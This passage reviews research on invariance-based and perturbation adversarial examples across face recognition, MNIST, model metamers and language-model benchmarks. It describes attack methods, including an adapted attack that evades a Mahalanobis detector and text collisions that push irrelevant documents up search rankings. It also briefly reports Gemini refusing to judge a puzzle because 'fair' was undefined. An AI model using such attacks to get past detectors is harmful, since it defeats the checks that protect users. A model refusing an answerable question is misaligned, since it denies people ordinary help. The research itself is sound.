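Tang and colleagues next retrained FaceNet three times, once on Type I examples and once on each of two kinds of Type II example. They again made all the examples by attacking the original network, trained on a random half of them together with LFW (a standard set of face photographs), and tested on the other half. They used logit pairing for the Type II examples and plain adversarial training for the Type I examples.

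| FaceNet retrained on | LFW photographs | Type I examples | Type II, single step | Type II, many steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type I examples | 99.0% | 55.4% | 98.7% | 99.8% |
| Type II, single step | 99.5% | 11.0% | 100.0% | 99.6% |
| Type II, many steps | 99.7% | 14.0% | 99.8% | 100.0% |

They conclude that retraining on Type II examples has little effect on Type I attacks, which fits the 11.0% and 14.0%. But retraining on Type I examples appears to help against Type II attacks (98.7% and 99.8% in the first row), which it shouldn't if different causes need different defences.

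The Type II scores are probably high because the small perturbations in those examples exploited the exact weights of the original FaceNet, and any retraining changes those weights. Retraining FaceNet on LFW alone would have been a useful control. If that network had also scored close to 99% on the old Type II examples, those columns would be almost no evidence of robustness. The table also has no row for FaceNet without retraining, so we can't tell whether 11.0% and 14.0% are improvements.

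The training and test examples behind the 55.4% score came from the same autoencoder, so FaceNet may have learned to recognise that autoencoder's style without getting better at telling people apart. Testing the retrained network on faces from another generator would help show whether this happened. A new Type I attack on the retrained network might also bring the score back down.

Balasubramanian and colleagues ran new attacks, using Level Set Traversal on networks that had trained on Type II examples. For ResNet-50, this training raised the largest pixel difference between the final image and its target from an average of 0.046 to 0.746, on a scale from 0 to 1, although the final images still plainly showed the target. This suggests that Type II training can offer some protection here, which is plausible because each final image is also a Type II example relative to its target. However,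 the triangle test showed that the training also worsened ResNet-50's insensitivity to large changes.

Balasubramanian and colleagues expect training on particular pairs of classes to fail because there are so many arms, but they didn't test this. Standard adversarial training also has to cover a huge number of possible perturbations, and it partly succeeds by generating new examples as the network changes.

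### Training on digits with new labels

Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (*On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, 2023) trained a digit classifier on images with small changes that alter the true label. They made 500 of these examples with the algorithm of Tramèr and colleagues, which borrows strokes from a similar training image of another class. Ten people labelled each example, and the most common answer became its label. The test set was 100 examples that people had drawn with a pixel editor. These weren't fitted to a particular network's weights, so they remain a valid test when the weights change, unlike the FaceNet examples.

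| Training | Ordinary digits | Type II examples | Invariance-based examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 99.9% | 0.0% | 80.0% |
| Type II | 96.2% | 88.9% | 57.9% |
| Standard, then invariance-based with original labels | 7.9% | 7.8% | 25.9% |
| Type II, then invariance-based with original labels | 92.0% | 17.4% | 28.0% |
| Standard, then invariance-based with human labels | 95.0% | 0.0% | 77.9% |
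| Type II, then invariance-based with human labels | 99.0% | 52.1% | 67.0% |
| Both together, with human labels | 96.0% | 79.0% | 71.0% |

Retraining with the original labels did great damage. If the attack has turned a "3" into an "8", training on the label "3" teaches the network to make the mistake that the attack exploits.

Rauter and colleagues recommend training on both kinds of example at once, which gave the best balance. If an attacker used invariance-based examples between 43% and 90% of the time, the resulting network would classify more of the attacker's examples correctly than either network in the first two rows. But on invariance-based examples alone, no network beat the 80.0% scored by the one with standard training. Combined training lowered that score less than Type II training alone did, and there is no sign that it taught the network to notice changes it had previously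 missed. With only 100 test images, the drop from 80.0% to 71.0% could also be chance.

The scores also fluctuated during training. At one point the combined method reached 87% on Type II and 76% on invariance-based examples, but choosing the best point in training by its test scores makes a method seem better than it is. Five hundred examples may be too few, and Rauter and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with more examples, other datasets and larger networks.

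### Calculating how the answer should change

Conventional robust training trains a model to keep its answer the same within a certain distance of an input, even where the true answer changes. *Training Image Derivatives* (Avrutskiy, 2023) avoids this in a task where the right answer can be calculated. The network predicts the positions of a cube's corners from a 41-by-41-pixel picture. The cube can move in three directions and turn about three axes. The reference answer comes from a formula that returns the cube whose picture is closest to the input.

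Suppose that someone adds a small change $D$ to the picture $I$. The judge looks for the combination of movements $v_1, \dots, v_6$ that best accounts for it:

$$\min_{v} \left\| \sum_{i=1}^{6} v_i \frac{\partial I}{\partial \nu_i} - D \right\|^2$$

Each derivative describes how the picture changes as the cube makes one of the six movements. If part of $D$ looks like a movement of the cube, the answer should change by the corresponding amount, and the rest of $D$ should have no effect. Training on this rule therefore discourages both faults. Avrutskiy reports that it produced a network twice as robust and five times as accurate as the best one from conventional robust training.

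This shows that a model doesn't always have to trade one kind of robustness for the other. But the method needs a smooth description of everything in the picture that matters, and nobody has one for ordinary photographs. The experiment also uses a distance between pictures in place of human judgment.

### Detecting noise-like inputs

Type I images that look like static should be easier to detect than natural-looking ones, since they resemble nothing in the training data. Out-of-distribution detectors look for such inputs. Some flag an image if the model's highest probability is low, or use a similar measure called energy, which they compute from the scores. Others look inside the network. A Mahalanobis detector takes the activity $h$ of an inner layer and measures how far it is from the average $\mu_c$ of the nearest class, allowing for the normal spread $\Sigma$ of the data:

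$$d(x) = \min_c \sqrt{(h - \mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (h - \mu_c)}$$

Borji tested these detectors on a CIFAR-10 network, with thresholds set to flag 5% of ordinary images. The two that use the model's scores flagged none of the Type I images, as expected, because the attack makes the model confident. The Mahalanobis detector flagged all of them, along with 98% of Type II examples and 70% of house-number photographs from another dataset. So the Mahalanobis detector, unlike feature squeezing, can catch both types of attack.

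But the detector flagged every Type I image even when the change was smallest and people could still easily recognise the objects. It was probably detecting traces of the attack procedure, and those traces can be removed. When Borji added the Mahalanobis distance to the attack's loss with a tiny weight, detection fell from 100% to 0%, while the attack still succeeded every time and changed the images just as much. The adapted attack also evaded a detector fitted to separate data, so the attacker doesn't need to know the detector's exact parameters. On a small vision transformer, the detector caught at most half of the images even before the attack adapted to it.

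Nie and colleagues call their noise images hard to defend against, but they attacked only normally trained networks. Borji attacked defended networks, taking each defence into account. With the largest changes, the attack succeeded 99% of the time against JPEG compression and 100% of the time against an adversarially trained network that kept 45% accuracy under Type II attack. He concludes that Type I and Type II robustness are unrelated, citing a correlation of about zero across the defences. This is weak evidence, because the attack succeeded almost every time against every defence, so Type I robustness hardly varied.

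Borji's measure of success could also miss a benefit of adversarial training. It requires a large pixel distance and an unchanged label, but doesn't measure whether the images made for the defended network are as unrecognisable as the others. Research on metamers, artificial inputs that produce nearly the same activity in a chosen layer as a real one, suggests that they may not be. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) summarises experiments by Feather and colleagues in which adversarial training did more than the other methods they tried to make metamers recognisable to people, though a gap remained. If the same holds for Borji's attack, adversarial training could make the images easier to recognise without lowering the attack's success rate.

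Another possible defence is to compare the model's answer with a second network's. *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, by Feather and colleagues, reports that metamers people can't recognise are usually unrecognisable to other networks too. An attacker could respond by targeting several networks at once, but *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) found that inputs made to match several networks together can look natural and recognisable. An attacker who had to match enough networks might therefore produce a picture that really shows the original object, which would no longer be a Type I attack. Neither paper tested this as a defence, and it would probably work less well against natural-looking images, some of which kept their original label on other networks about 70% of the time.

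## Tests with human observers

A Type I attack succeeds only if the true label has changed. Pixel distance can't establish this, so for most images researchers have to ask people what the new input shows. Few of the attack experiments included such a test. Tang and colleagues had thirty annotators judge their face images, but the 2018 invertible-network study used no annotators.

The most thorough check on labels comes from two papers about handwritten digits. Jacobsen and colleagues published the first version in 2019, and the same five researchers extended it in 2020 (Tramèr et al.). Many of the figures are identical, so the papers amount to one experiment.

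### Small changes that turn one digit into another

Human labels are expensive, so the team made a single set of altered digits, without using any model, and tested every model on it. Their algorithm searches for the smallest change that gives an image a different true label.

One version is designed to change as few pixels as possible. If the original is an "8", the algorithm goes through the training images of all other digits and tries many slight variations of each. It may rotate an image by up to 20 degrees, shift it by up to 6 pixels, slant it or resize it, none of which should change what digit it shows. It picks the variation closest to the "8", perhaps a "3", and marks every pixel where the two differ by more than half the range from blank to ink.

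Some of the marked pixels belong to the strokes that distinguish an "8" from a "3", while others only reflect how that digit happened to be written. To separate them, the algorithm groups the marked pixels into regions and tries changing every combination of regions, so three regions give eight candidates. A generative model trained on digits then scores how much each candidate looks like a real "3". This halved the number of changed pixels on average, and successful examples had a mean of 25.9 changed pixels out of 784.

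The other version limits the change in each pixel's value to 0.3 or 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. It chooses a promising target class (a "7" or a "4" for a "1"), finds a well-aligned example and shifts every pixel's value towards that example as far as the limit allows. For comparison, one of the researchers altered 50 random test digits by hand, using an image editor that enforced the limit.

Forty people then labelled 100 digits each, half of them unaltered. All the labellers agreed on 98 of the 100 unaltered digits, and more than 90% agreed on the other two. An altered digit counted as a success if at least 70% of its labellers gave it the same new label.

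| How the team altered the digits | Share that people gave a new label |
|---|---|
| Algorithm, as few pixels as possible | 55% |
| Algorithm, each pixel by at most 0.3 | 21% |
| By hand, each pixel by at most 0.3 | 26% |
| Algorithm, each pixel by at most 0.4 | 37% |
| By hand, each pixel by at most 0.4 | 88% |

The 55% is probably a little too high under the 70% rule. Tramèr and colleagues count 55 digits with a new label, 34 with the old one and 18 without a consensus. These add up to 107, though there were only 100 digits. The text of the 2019 paper gives 48 instead of 55, which brings the total to 100. The higher number probably includes every digit whose most common label was new, since the team used that looser rule to choose images for the model tests. The 21% is probably too high as well, because the 2019 text gives 14.

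Each altered digit also received few labels. If forty people labelled 50 altered digits each, they produced 2,000 labels, or about five for each of the 400 altered digits in the table. This small number affects the result for any single image more than the overall percentages.

At a limit of 0.4, the researcher working by hand changed the label more than twice as often as the algorithm did. The algorithm's figures therefore underestimate how often a digit's label can be changed within that limit.

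### How often models agreed with people

Tramèr and colleagues tested an undefended network (ResNet-18) and five models built to resist Type II attacks. Two were trained adversarially. The third, ABS ("analysis by synthesis"), classifies a digit by how well a model of each class can reproduce it. The fourth, Binary-ABS, does the same after rounding every pixel to black or white. The fifth uses a sparse Fourier transform to remove changes to isolated pixels.

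In the table, "Type II" is the share of images that a model still labels correctly under a Type II attack. "New label" is how often the model agrees with people on the altered digits, counting only digits whose label really changed.

| Model | Few pixels: Type II | Few pixels: new label | Limit 0.3: Type II | Limit 0.3: new label | Limit 0.4: Type II | Limit 0.4: new label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
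| Undefended | 0% | 80% | 0% | 33% | 0% | 51% |
| Sparse Fourier | 45% | 38% | 8% | 19% | 0% | 27% |
| ABS | 43% | 58% | 8% | 14% | 0% | 18% |
| Binary-ABS | 63% | 47% | 77% | 0% | 60% | 8% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_\infty$ limit 0.3 | 0% | 56% | 92% | 0% | 7% | 16% |
| Adversarial training, $\ell_2$ limit 2 | 40% | 27% | 1% | 5% | 0% | 19% |

Every defended model agreed with people less often than the undefended network did. When changes were limited to 0.3, the two models that best resisted Type II attacks never gave the new label that people chose. Agreement was higher at 0.4 because a larger change is more likely to alter a model's answer. Some of these models were tested on changes that their defences were not designed for. For example, the $\ell_\infty$ model was tested on digits with a few completely changed pixels. The models still made errors in these tests, though the errors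 don't contradict any claim made for the defences.

The comparison depends heavily on the undefended network, which has a different architecture from several of the others. The 2019 paper used another baseline, whose labels matched people's on 54% of the few-pixel digits and none of the digits altered by up to 0.3. ABS and the $\ell_\infty$ model scored slightly higher on the few-pixel digits, at 58% and 56%. Only 21 of the digits altered by up to 0.3 changed their label, so the undefended network's 33% is seven images.

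A more controlled experiment in the 2020 paper avoids the problem with the baseline. The team trained one architecture repeatedly and varied only the size of the Type II perturbations, from 0 to 0.4. Networks trained with larger perturbations gave the new label less often. The same pattern appeared in a second series, trained to resist changes concentrated in a few pixels, and in the networks that Rauter and colleagues trained later.

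Adversarial training helped only up to about the limit used in training, but it also did harm beyond that limit. A network trained with a limit of 0.3 was right 92% of the time under Type II attacks of that size, but 7% of the time at 0.4. A network trained with a limit of 0.2 did worse than an undefended one on digits altered by 0.3 or more.

### When a valid certificate covers a wrong answer

Adversarial training is only known to work against the attacks that someone has tried. A certified model comes with a mathematical proof about every possible change up to a given size. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model by Zhang and colleagues with a certified accuracy of 87% on MNIST at a limit of 0.4. This means that, for 87% of the test images, the model provably returns the original label for every image $x'$ with

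$$\|x' - x\|_\infty \leq 0.4$$

On the 100 digits that the algorithm altered within this limit, the model returned the original label 96% of the time, but its label matched the one people gave only 63% of the time (60% in the paper's introduction). On the 50 digits altered by hand, the model's label matched people's 12% of the time.

These are almost exactly the scores expected from a model that ignored the changes. People gave a new label to 37% of the algorithm's digits and 88% of the handmade ones, so always repeating the original label would be right 63% and 12% of the time. The proof correctly shows that the model's answer stays the same, but this guarantees a correct answer only if the true label also stays the same.

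The certificate is possible partly because nearly all MNIST pixels are close to 0 or 1. If an attacker can change each pixel by at most 0.4, ink stays above about 0.6 and blank paper stays below about 0.4. Rounding at 0.5, as in Jacobsen and colleagues' example, therefore recovers most of the original digit, whatever the attacker does. But the task is to label digits as people do, and people don't read digits by rounding pixels, even if the original is arguably still there in some sense.

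The handmade digits also show that a certificate this strong should have been a warning. For 44 of those 50 test images, at least one change within the limit changed the label people gave the image. A classifier that agreed with people on every image would count as "not robust" on at least those 44, so its robust accuracy would be at most 12%, far below the certified model's.

### Why a distance limit forces errors

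A model can resist Type II attacks without missing real changes. Jacobsen and colleagues illustrate this with a linear map, which multiplies its input by a matrix. The map's sensitivity depends on the direction the matrix stretches most, while its tendency to miss changes depends on the directions the matrix shrinks most or removes, so one can adjust the two separately. The two goals conflict when a distance is used to decide which changes the model should ignore.

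Tramèr and colleagues start with an input $x$ whose true label is $y$ and define the gap $\varepsilon^*(x)$ as the size of the smallest change that makes it a member of another class. With $f_2$ as the reference judge,

$$\varepsilon^*(x) = \min\{\|\Delta\| : f_2(x + \Delta) \text{ is a real class other than } y\}$$

They then ask what happens when the model has to keep its answer the same within a distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$.

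Suppose each input consists of two numbers. The first decides the label, "yes" if it is positive and "no" if it is negative, and the second is irrelevant, like the brightness of a background. The input (1, 0) is a "yes", and the nearest "no" inputs are just over 1 unit away, just beyond (0, 0). The input (1, 5) is also a "yes", but it is 5 units away from (1, 0).

If $\varepsilon$ is 0.5, the model has to answer "yes" only within half a unit of (1, 0). It may still answer "no" at (1, 5), where only the background has changed, so a Type II attack remains possible. If $\varepsilon$ is 2, the model must answer "yes" at (−0.5, 0), which is 1.5 units away, even though the correct answer there is "no". The requirement itself thus creates an invariance-based adversarial example. Protecting (1, 5) would require an $\varepsilon$ of at least 5, which would force the model to answer wrongly over a much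 larger area.

No value of $\varepsilon$ avoids both errors, because the distance treats the two numbers alike and the judge does not. The same argument applies whenever some input with the original label is further from $x$ than the nearest input with a different label. A perfect classifier makes neither error, so Type I and Type II robustness are compatible in principle, but making answers constant within a fixed distance cannot achieve both in these cases.

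Jacobsen and colleagues use the sphere task to show that testing with only one kind of attack can mislead. When a classifier ignores some coordinates, Type II attacks work only from the outer sphere and invariance-based attacks only from the inner sphere. A tester who used one kind could therefore conclude that the classifier was perfectly safe on one of the spheres.

The argument implies an error only when the limit is larger than the gap. It doesn't explain why networks trained with smaller limits also matched people's answers less often, or why a model that doesn't respond to real differences can score well on ordinary test images.

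### Overly robust features

Tramèr and colleagues answer the second question by pointing to what they call overly robust features, which predict the label in a particular dataset and are very hard to disturb, but are not the features people use.

The example has two classes, +1 and −1. The first coordinate of each input is half the class, +0.5 or −0.5, and the judge looks only at its sign. The second coordinate is always +1 or −1. In the world at large it is almost unrelated to the class, matching it, say, 50.5% of the time. But people who build datasets leave out odd cases, so in the tidied data it might match the class 99% of the time.

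A classifier that uses only the sign of the second coordinate is then 99% accurate on both training and test data. It is also robust, because no change smaller than 1 can flip its answer. But the true label flips when the first coordinate moves by slightly more than 0.5. An attacker who can change each coordinate by up to 0.99 can therefore make this classifier wrong every time. In Tang and colleagues' terms, the first coordinate is a missing feature and the second is an unnecessary one that is harder to disturb.

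The example has many other coordinates, each weakly related to the class. The most accurate classifier on the tidied data uses these too, and an attacker can flip its answer by changing all of them slightly. So ordinary training leads to a Type II weakness, and requiring robustness over too large a distance favours the second coordinate.

For real digits, Tramèr and colleagues suggest the number of pixels above 0.5 as a feature of this kind. This number is presumably not very informative across all the ways of writing an "8", but in MNIST it is fairly predictive, and changing each pixel by up to 0.4 hardly affects it. MNIST also makes excessive robustness easy to learn because its digits are centred, straightened and nearly black and white. Training would fail if images of different classes lay within the distance limit of each other, but the dataset contains few such in-between digits.

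If this explanation is right, varying the irrelevant features during training should help. Tramèr and colleagues slightly rotated and shifted the training digits before adding the Type II perturbations. This made it harder to train networks that resisted large perturbations. The resulting networks agreed with people more often, but those trained with large perturbations still did worse than an undefended network.

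### Beyond handwritten digits

The human study used only MNIST, which in 2020 was the only image task with models that resisted Type II attacks even when the changes to the input were large. For photographs, the evidence is indirect. Tramèr and colleagues cite work in which a change of 16 grey levels out of 255 can make a photograph of a cat look like the print on a shower curtain. Cats and shower curtains are both ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-10, changes of 25 levels can reliably mislead people, while some defences aim to keep the model's answer the same for changes of up to 32.

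These results suggest that some defences for photographs also require too much stability. They don't show how often this happens, because the study didn't test such photographs on both people and robust models. The true label of a photograph can also be harder to determine. Jacobsen and colleagues removed the tennis ball from a picture labelled "tennis ball", which changed the picture less, by $\ell_2$ distance, than some imperceptible noise does. They admit the case is ambiguous, because the picture contained two objects.

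### Images that match a model's inner activity

Neuroscientists have tested people on model metamers, a different kind of Type I input that involves no attacker. In perception research, metamers are physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart, such as two mixtures of light that look the same colour. A model metamer is an input that produces matching activity to a natural input at one stage of a neural network. If the network processes images as people do, people should recognise the metamer as the same kind of object as the one in the natural image.

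Feather, Durango and colleagues (2019) introduced this test for image and speech networks in *Metamers of neural networks reveal divergence from human perceptual systems*. People recognised metamers from early layers but not from deep ones. A much larger study, *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, followed in 2023.

To make a metamer, Feather's team records the activity $A$ that a photograph produces at one stage of the network. The search then starts from random noise and adjusts its pixels to minimise

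$$\frac{\|A - A'\|}{\|A\|}$$

where $A'$ is the activity that the altered noise produces. The network's weights stay fixed for all 24,000 steps. Once the activity matches at one stage, it also matches at every later stage, because each stage receives its input from the one before. The network therefore gives the metamer and the photograph the same label.

The team kept a metamer only if the network gave it the same label as the photograph and the network's activity for the two images matched much more closely than chance. They set the chance level by comparing a million random pairs of training images, using three measures of similarity. This check rules out the possibility that the pictures were unrecognisable because the search had failed.

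The visual tests used 400 photographs, 25 from each of 16 categories such as "bear", "chair" and "truck". A participant saw a picture for 0.3 seconds, then a noise pattern, and chose one of 16 icons, so guessing would be right 6.25% of the time. Each participant saw only one version of each image, either the photograph or one of its metamers, so nobody could use the original as a hint. About twenty people took part online in each experiment, and the analysis covers 270 people who passed the attention checks. In an earlier laboratory version of the task, people recognised 88.8% of natural photographs.

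For all ten standard networks, people recognised the metamers less accurately from stage to stage and were close to guessing at the last stages. The networks still classified the metamers as accurately as the photographs. Late metamers mostly looked like noise, and people's wrong answers had no reliable pattern, which suggests that they did not get even a vague impression of the object.

Two speech networks gave the same result. Participants listened to two-second clips and tried to pick the middle word from 793 options. Metamers from late stages sounded like noise, and recognition dropped sharply.

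Late metamers resemble Type I examples in that they keep the model's answer but are unrecognisable to people. They are not invariance-based examples as Tramèr and colleagues define them, because people don't see another real class in them. Participants had to choose an icon even when they recognised nothing in the image.

### What made metamers recognisable

Feather and colleagues tried several changes to the networks and one to the search:

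| Change | Effect on people's recognition of visual metamers |
|---|---|
| Larger training sets | Recognition still fell to near chance at late stages |
| Training without labels | Better at some middle stages, near chance at the last |
| Training on restyled images, to reduce reliance on texture | No detectable improvement |
| Training with random perturbations | Much less benefit than adversarial training |
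| Adversarial training | Clear improvement, but late metamers still less recognisable than photographs |
| Smoothing before the network reduces its resolution | Large improvement at middle stages, little at the last |
| A search that favours smooth images | Some improvement, less than from adversarial training |

Networks trained without labels learn to give similar outputs to different crops of the same photograph, which directly trains them for stability. Metamers from their late layers were still unrecognisable to people, so labels and the loss functions that go with them can't be the whole cause.

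For speech, adversarial training helped in four of five cases when it perturbed the sound wave. It helped more when it perturbed the cochleagram, an inner representation of the sound's frequencies over time.

Adversarial training succeeded in the metamer test, but in the digit study it made models miss more real changes. Both results can hold because the tests measure different things. The digit test measures whether the final label changes after a small, meaningful edit, while the metamer test shows what an image can look like if it must reproduce the activity of a whole layer, with no limit on its distance from the original. A network's layers may represent recognisable shapes while its final decision is still too stable around each training digit. Tramèr and colleagues mention a similar contrast with another team's finding that it is hard to make robust models give nearly identical scores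 to two images with different true labels. The trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues describe implies that robust models too often give such images the same label.

Resistance to Type II attacks doesn't by itself predict how recognisable a model's metamers are to people. Across 26 visual models the correlation was 0.73, but this came mainly from the difference between models with and without adversarial training. Among 25 adversarially trained models it was 0.31 and not statistically significant, though a sample this small can't rule out a modest relationship. Two modified versions of AlexNet resisted Type II attacks equally well, but people recognised one model's metamers much more often than the other's.

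### Each model's private invariances

Feather and colleagues also showed each network's metamers to the other networks. Metamers from the late stages of a standard ResNet50 were generally unrecognisable to the other networks, as they were to people. Across 219 stages of visual networks and 144 stages of speech networks, average recognition by other networks closely tracked recognition by people.

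All networks that recognise chairs should share the invariances that the task requires, such as ignoring a chair's position. If a metamer made for one network changed only such things, the other networks would still recognise it as a chair. If they can't, it must have changed something that they use and the first network ignores. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. This fits the noise attacks by Nie and colleagues, whose images rarely kept their label on a second network.

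Other networks recognised metamers from adversarially trained networks more often, so the training probably removed some of the private invariances. If it had merely replaced them with different ones, recognition by other networks would not have improved.

Because people and other networks fail to recognise the same metamers, Feather and colleagues suggest using networks to screen for unrecognisable images. This gives some support to Borji's use of an independent network in place of human observers. But human recognition closely matches the average of many networks over whole stages, so one network's classification of a single image is much less informative.

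People may have private invariances too. Each person could have a set of strange images that look like a chair to them and like noise to everyone else. The search that finds such images for a network requires access to its activity and gradients, so nobody can run it on a brain. Feather and colleagues reply that private invariances can't be an unavoidable result of recognising objects, since changes to a network's training and architecture reduced them substantially, but this doesn't show that people have none.

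### Criticism and follow-up work

In reviews published by the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2019), one reviewer of the 2019 paper objected that readers of earlier literature could have expected most of the results. Noise images that networks classify confidently had been known since 2014. The reviewer acknowledged that earlier papers had not reported how closely their images matched the network's activity, and no longer argued for rejection. Another reviewer found nothing new in the algorithms but considered the combination of methods original and useful.

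Another reason to run the test, according to the 2023 paper, is that researchers who visualised networks had rarely measured whether people could recognise the resulting images. They had also often added a preference for natural-looking images, which hides the discrepancy that metamers reveal.

The test is a limited measure of how human-like a network is. A network that copied its input unchanged would pass, because each photograph's only metamer would be the photograph itself. The search also starts from noise and doesn't sample evenly from all possible metamers, so it can show that unrecognisable metamers exist but not how common they are. With only 16 options, people can sometimes guess correctly from a badly distorted picture, so the scores for improved networks somewhat overstate how recognisable their metamers are.

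*Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) confirmed that late metamers of single networks are unrecognisable. To match several networks at once, its method switches between them every few steps of the search, so that changes that suit only one network don't last. The resulting pictures can be recognisable, which is further evidence that the noise comes largely from private invariances. *Model Metamers Reveal Invariances in Graph Neural Networks* (2025) extends the metamer method to networks that process graphs, which are sets of items and the links between them.

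Researchers have so far used the test mainly to evaluate models of perception. Josh McDermott, the senior researcher on the 2023 study, told MIT News that the test should become part of the standard set for such models. *MAME* uses people's perceptual feedback to guide the search for metamers, which offers a way to study human invariances without access to brain activity.

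## Tests on language models

In text, a Type I attack rewords an input so that the correct answer changes but the model's answer doesn't. If a paraphrase leaves the correct answer unchanged, the model should give the same answer. When the correct answer does change, the model often gives a new answer that is also wrong. These errors also lower accuracy on altered questions, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure Type I errors alone.

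Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) give an example from school arithmetic in *Recitation over Reasoning*. A boat that travels at 15 km/h in still water sails downstream from A to B in 8 hours, with a current of 3 km/h, and the question is how long the return trip takes. The boat moves at 18 km/h downstream, so the distance is 144 km, and the return at 12 km/h takes 12 hours. If the boat instead drifts from A to B in 8 hours, it moves only as fast as the current, so the distance is 24 km and the return takes 2 hours. OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons at length before answering, gave 12 hours both times. The published summary of its reasoning on the second version includes the 8-hour trip but not the drifting. The model made the same mistake with "floating", but detected the change when the question contained both words.

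### Early attacks on text models

Feng, Wallace and colleagues (2018), in *Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult*, deleted words from questions for as long as the model's answer stayed the same. At each step, they used the gradient to estimate how much each word mattered to the model's confidence, then removed the least important one. On SQuAD, where a model finds the answer to a question in a paragraph, this shortened questions to 2.3 words on average. A question about what Tesla spent Astor's money on was reduced to "did", and the model's confidence in its original answer rose from 78% to 91%. People scored 80.6 on the full questions and 31.7 on the shortened ones, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match with the correct answer. Shortening the question to "did" left it with no right answer instead of giving it a different one, so these inputs resemble static that a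 digit classifier labels "3".

The attack in *Undersensitivity in Neural Reading Comprehension* (Welbl, Minervini and colleagues, 2020) keeps the question meaningful but changes what it asks, searching for a version that gets the same answer with even higher probability. *Semantics Altering Modifications for Evaluating Comprehension in Machine Reading* (2020) measured how often reading comprehension models repeat their original answer when they get an altered passage wrong. This happened 82% of the time, counting only cases where the model had answered both the original passage and a control version correctly. These models usually answer with a phrase from the passage, which leaves them few plausible alternatives, so one shouldn't expect the same rate in mathematics.

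Song, Rush and Shmatikov (2020), in *Adversarial Semantic Collisions*, attacked models that judge whether two texts are similar. They searched for texts that were unrelated to a given query but that the model treated as a match. Words can't be changed by small amounts, as gradient methods require, so they represented each position in the text as a weighted mixture of the whole vocabulary, adjusted the weights by gradient, and then looked for real words that fit. On pairs of questions from the website Quora, the attacked model was 97% confident on average that the unrelated texts were paraphrases. In document search, inserting such a text moved irrelevant documents from a median rank of 1,000 to about 10. Most of the texts were incoherent. When the search also favoured fluent language, the model still ranked the irrelevant text as the best reply in a conversation 86% of the time, compared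 with 99% without that restriction.

In *Balanced Adversarial Training*, Chen, Ji and Evans (2022) looked for the trade-off that Tramèr and colleagues had found in digit classifiers. They call a model fickle if its answer changes when it shouldn't, and obstinate if its answer stays the same when it should change. Their fickleness attack replaces words with synonyms, and their obstinacy attack replaces one word with its opposite. In one case, a question about the "difference" between analog and digital systems became one about their "sameness". The language model BERT still classed it as a duplicate of the unaltered question, and its confidence rose from 92.2% to 97.6%.

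The table gives the attacks' success rates on BERT in a task where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another:

| Training | Synonym attack | Antonym attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 36.6% | 57.5% |
| SAFER (random synonym swaps) | 10.6% | 63.3% |
| A2T (conventional adversarial training) | 21.7% | 56.5% |
| Balanced | 25.7% | 34.3% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that training against fickleness alone can make a model more obstinate. The SAFER results fit that conclusion, but A2T reduced fickleness substantially and barely changed obstinacy, so the trade-off may depend on the method or on how strongly it is applied. Balanced training moves the synonym version of a sentence closer to the original in the model's inner representation and the antonym version farther away. Because the training and the attack use the same kind of antonym swap, the improvement may not extend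 to other changes of meaning. An antonym doesn't always change the correct label, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge, so the model's answer may have been correct in some of the attacks counted as successful.

### Altered versions of familiar problems

With larger models, researchers have mostly altered well-known problems and counted the errors. Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *MATH-Perturb*, started from 279 of the hardest problems in MATH, a public collection of competition questions. Twelve annotators with strong mathematical backgrounds wrote two new versions of each, changing as little text as possible. The old method still solves the simple version but not the hard one, and both have a different answer from the original. These are the results for six of the eighteen models:

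| Model | Original | Simple version | Hard version | Hard-version errors that match the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% | 9 of 60 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% | 10 of 61 |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% | 5 of 77 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% | 14 of 169 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% | 13 of 171 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.6% | 31.5% | 10.0% | 18 of 251 |

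The last column comes closest to a count of Type I errors. Each of the eighteen models gave the old answer to between 5 and 18 of the 279 hard versions, or roughly 2% to 6%. This is probably a slight overestimate, because it includes problems whose original version the model also got wrong. Accuracy fell by much more, but the annotators deliberately made the hard versions harder, so it would have fallen somewhat even if the models had noticed every change.

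Huang and colleagues also read 20 errors from each of two models. They attribute 40% of the o1-mini errors and 25% of the Claude 3.5 Sonnet errors to memorisation, meaning that the model assumed the old conditions or applied the old method without checking whether it still worked. If such an error leads to a wrong answer that differs from the original problem's answer, the model has missed the change, but the result isn't a Type I error judged by the final answer.

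The errors are also inconsistent. One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting in a row, which is 1/12. In the altered version, the three give presentations in a set order, and the second presenter must have been sitting between the other two, which lowers the probability to 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet still answered 1/12. In 20 further attempts at the altered version, it was right half the time and made this error about three times. When a model samples its answers at random, it repeats the original answer only with some probability.

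Yan and colleagues report much larger falls. Their 17 annotators collected classic puzzles, mostly at primary-school level, and changed a condition in each so that the solution needed a different idea. On the 158 text pairs, which are in Chinese, DeepSeek-R1 fell from 86.5% to 22.7%, o1 from 86.1% to 29.9%, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 77.3% to 26.8%. The average fall was 52 points. The altered puzzles are still elementary, so added difficulty is a less convincing explanation here than in *MATH-Perturb*. But the annotators picked originals that leading models could already solve, so some fall was likely whatever the change. GPT-4o graded the answers only as right or wrong, so we can't tell from the scores how many wrong answers repeated the original solution, like the boat's 12 hours.

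The models may have treated the changed word as a typo and answered the question the user seemed to mean. Yan and colleagues tested this by telling the models that the problems were correct and should be read literally. This raised o1's score on the altered puzzles to 41.0%, but the average gap between original and altered puzzles was still 47 points. Assumed typos can therefore explain some of the errors, but apparently not most. The instruction also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original puzzles from 81.9% to 44.4%. In one case, it refused to judge whether a game was fair because the question didn't define "fair".

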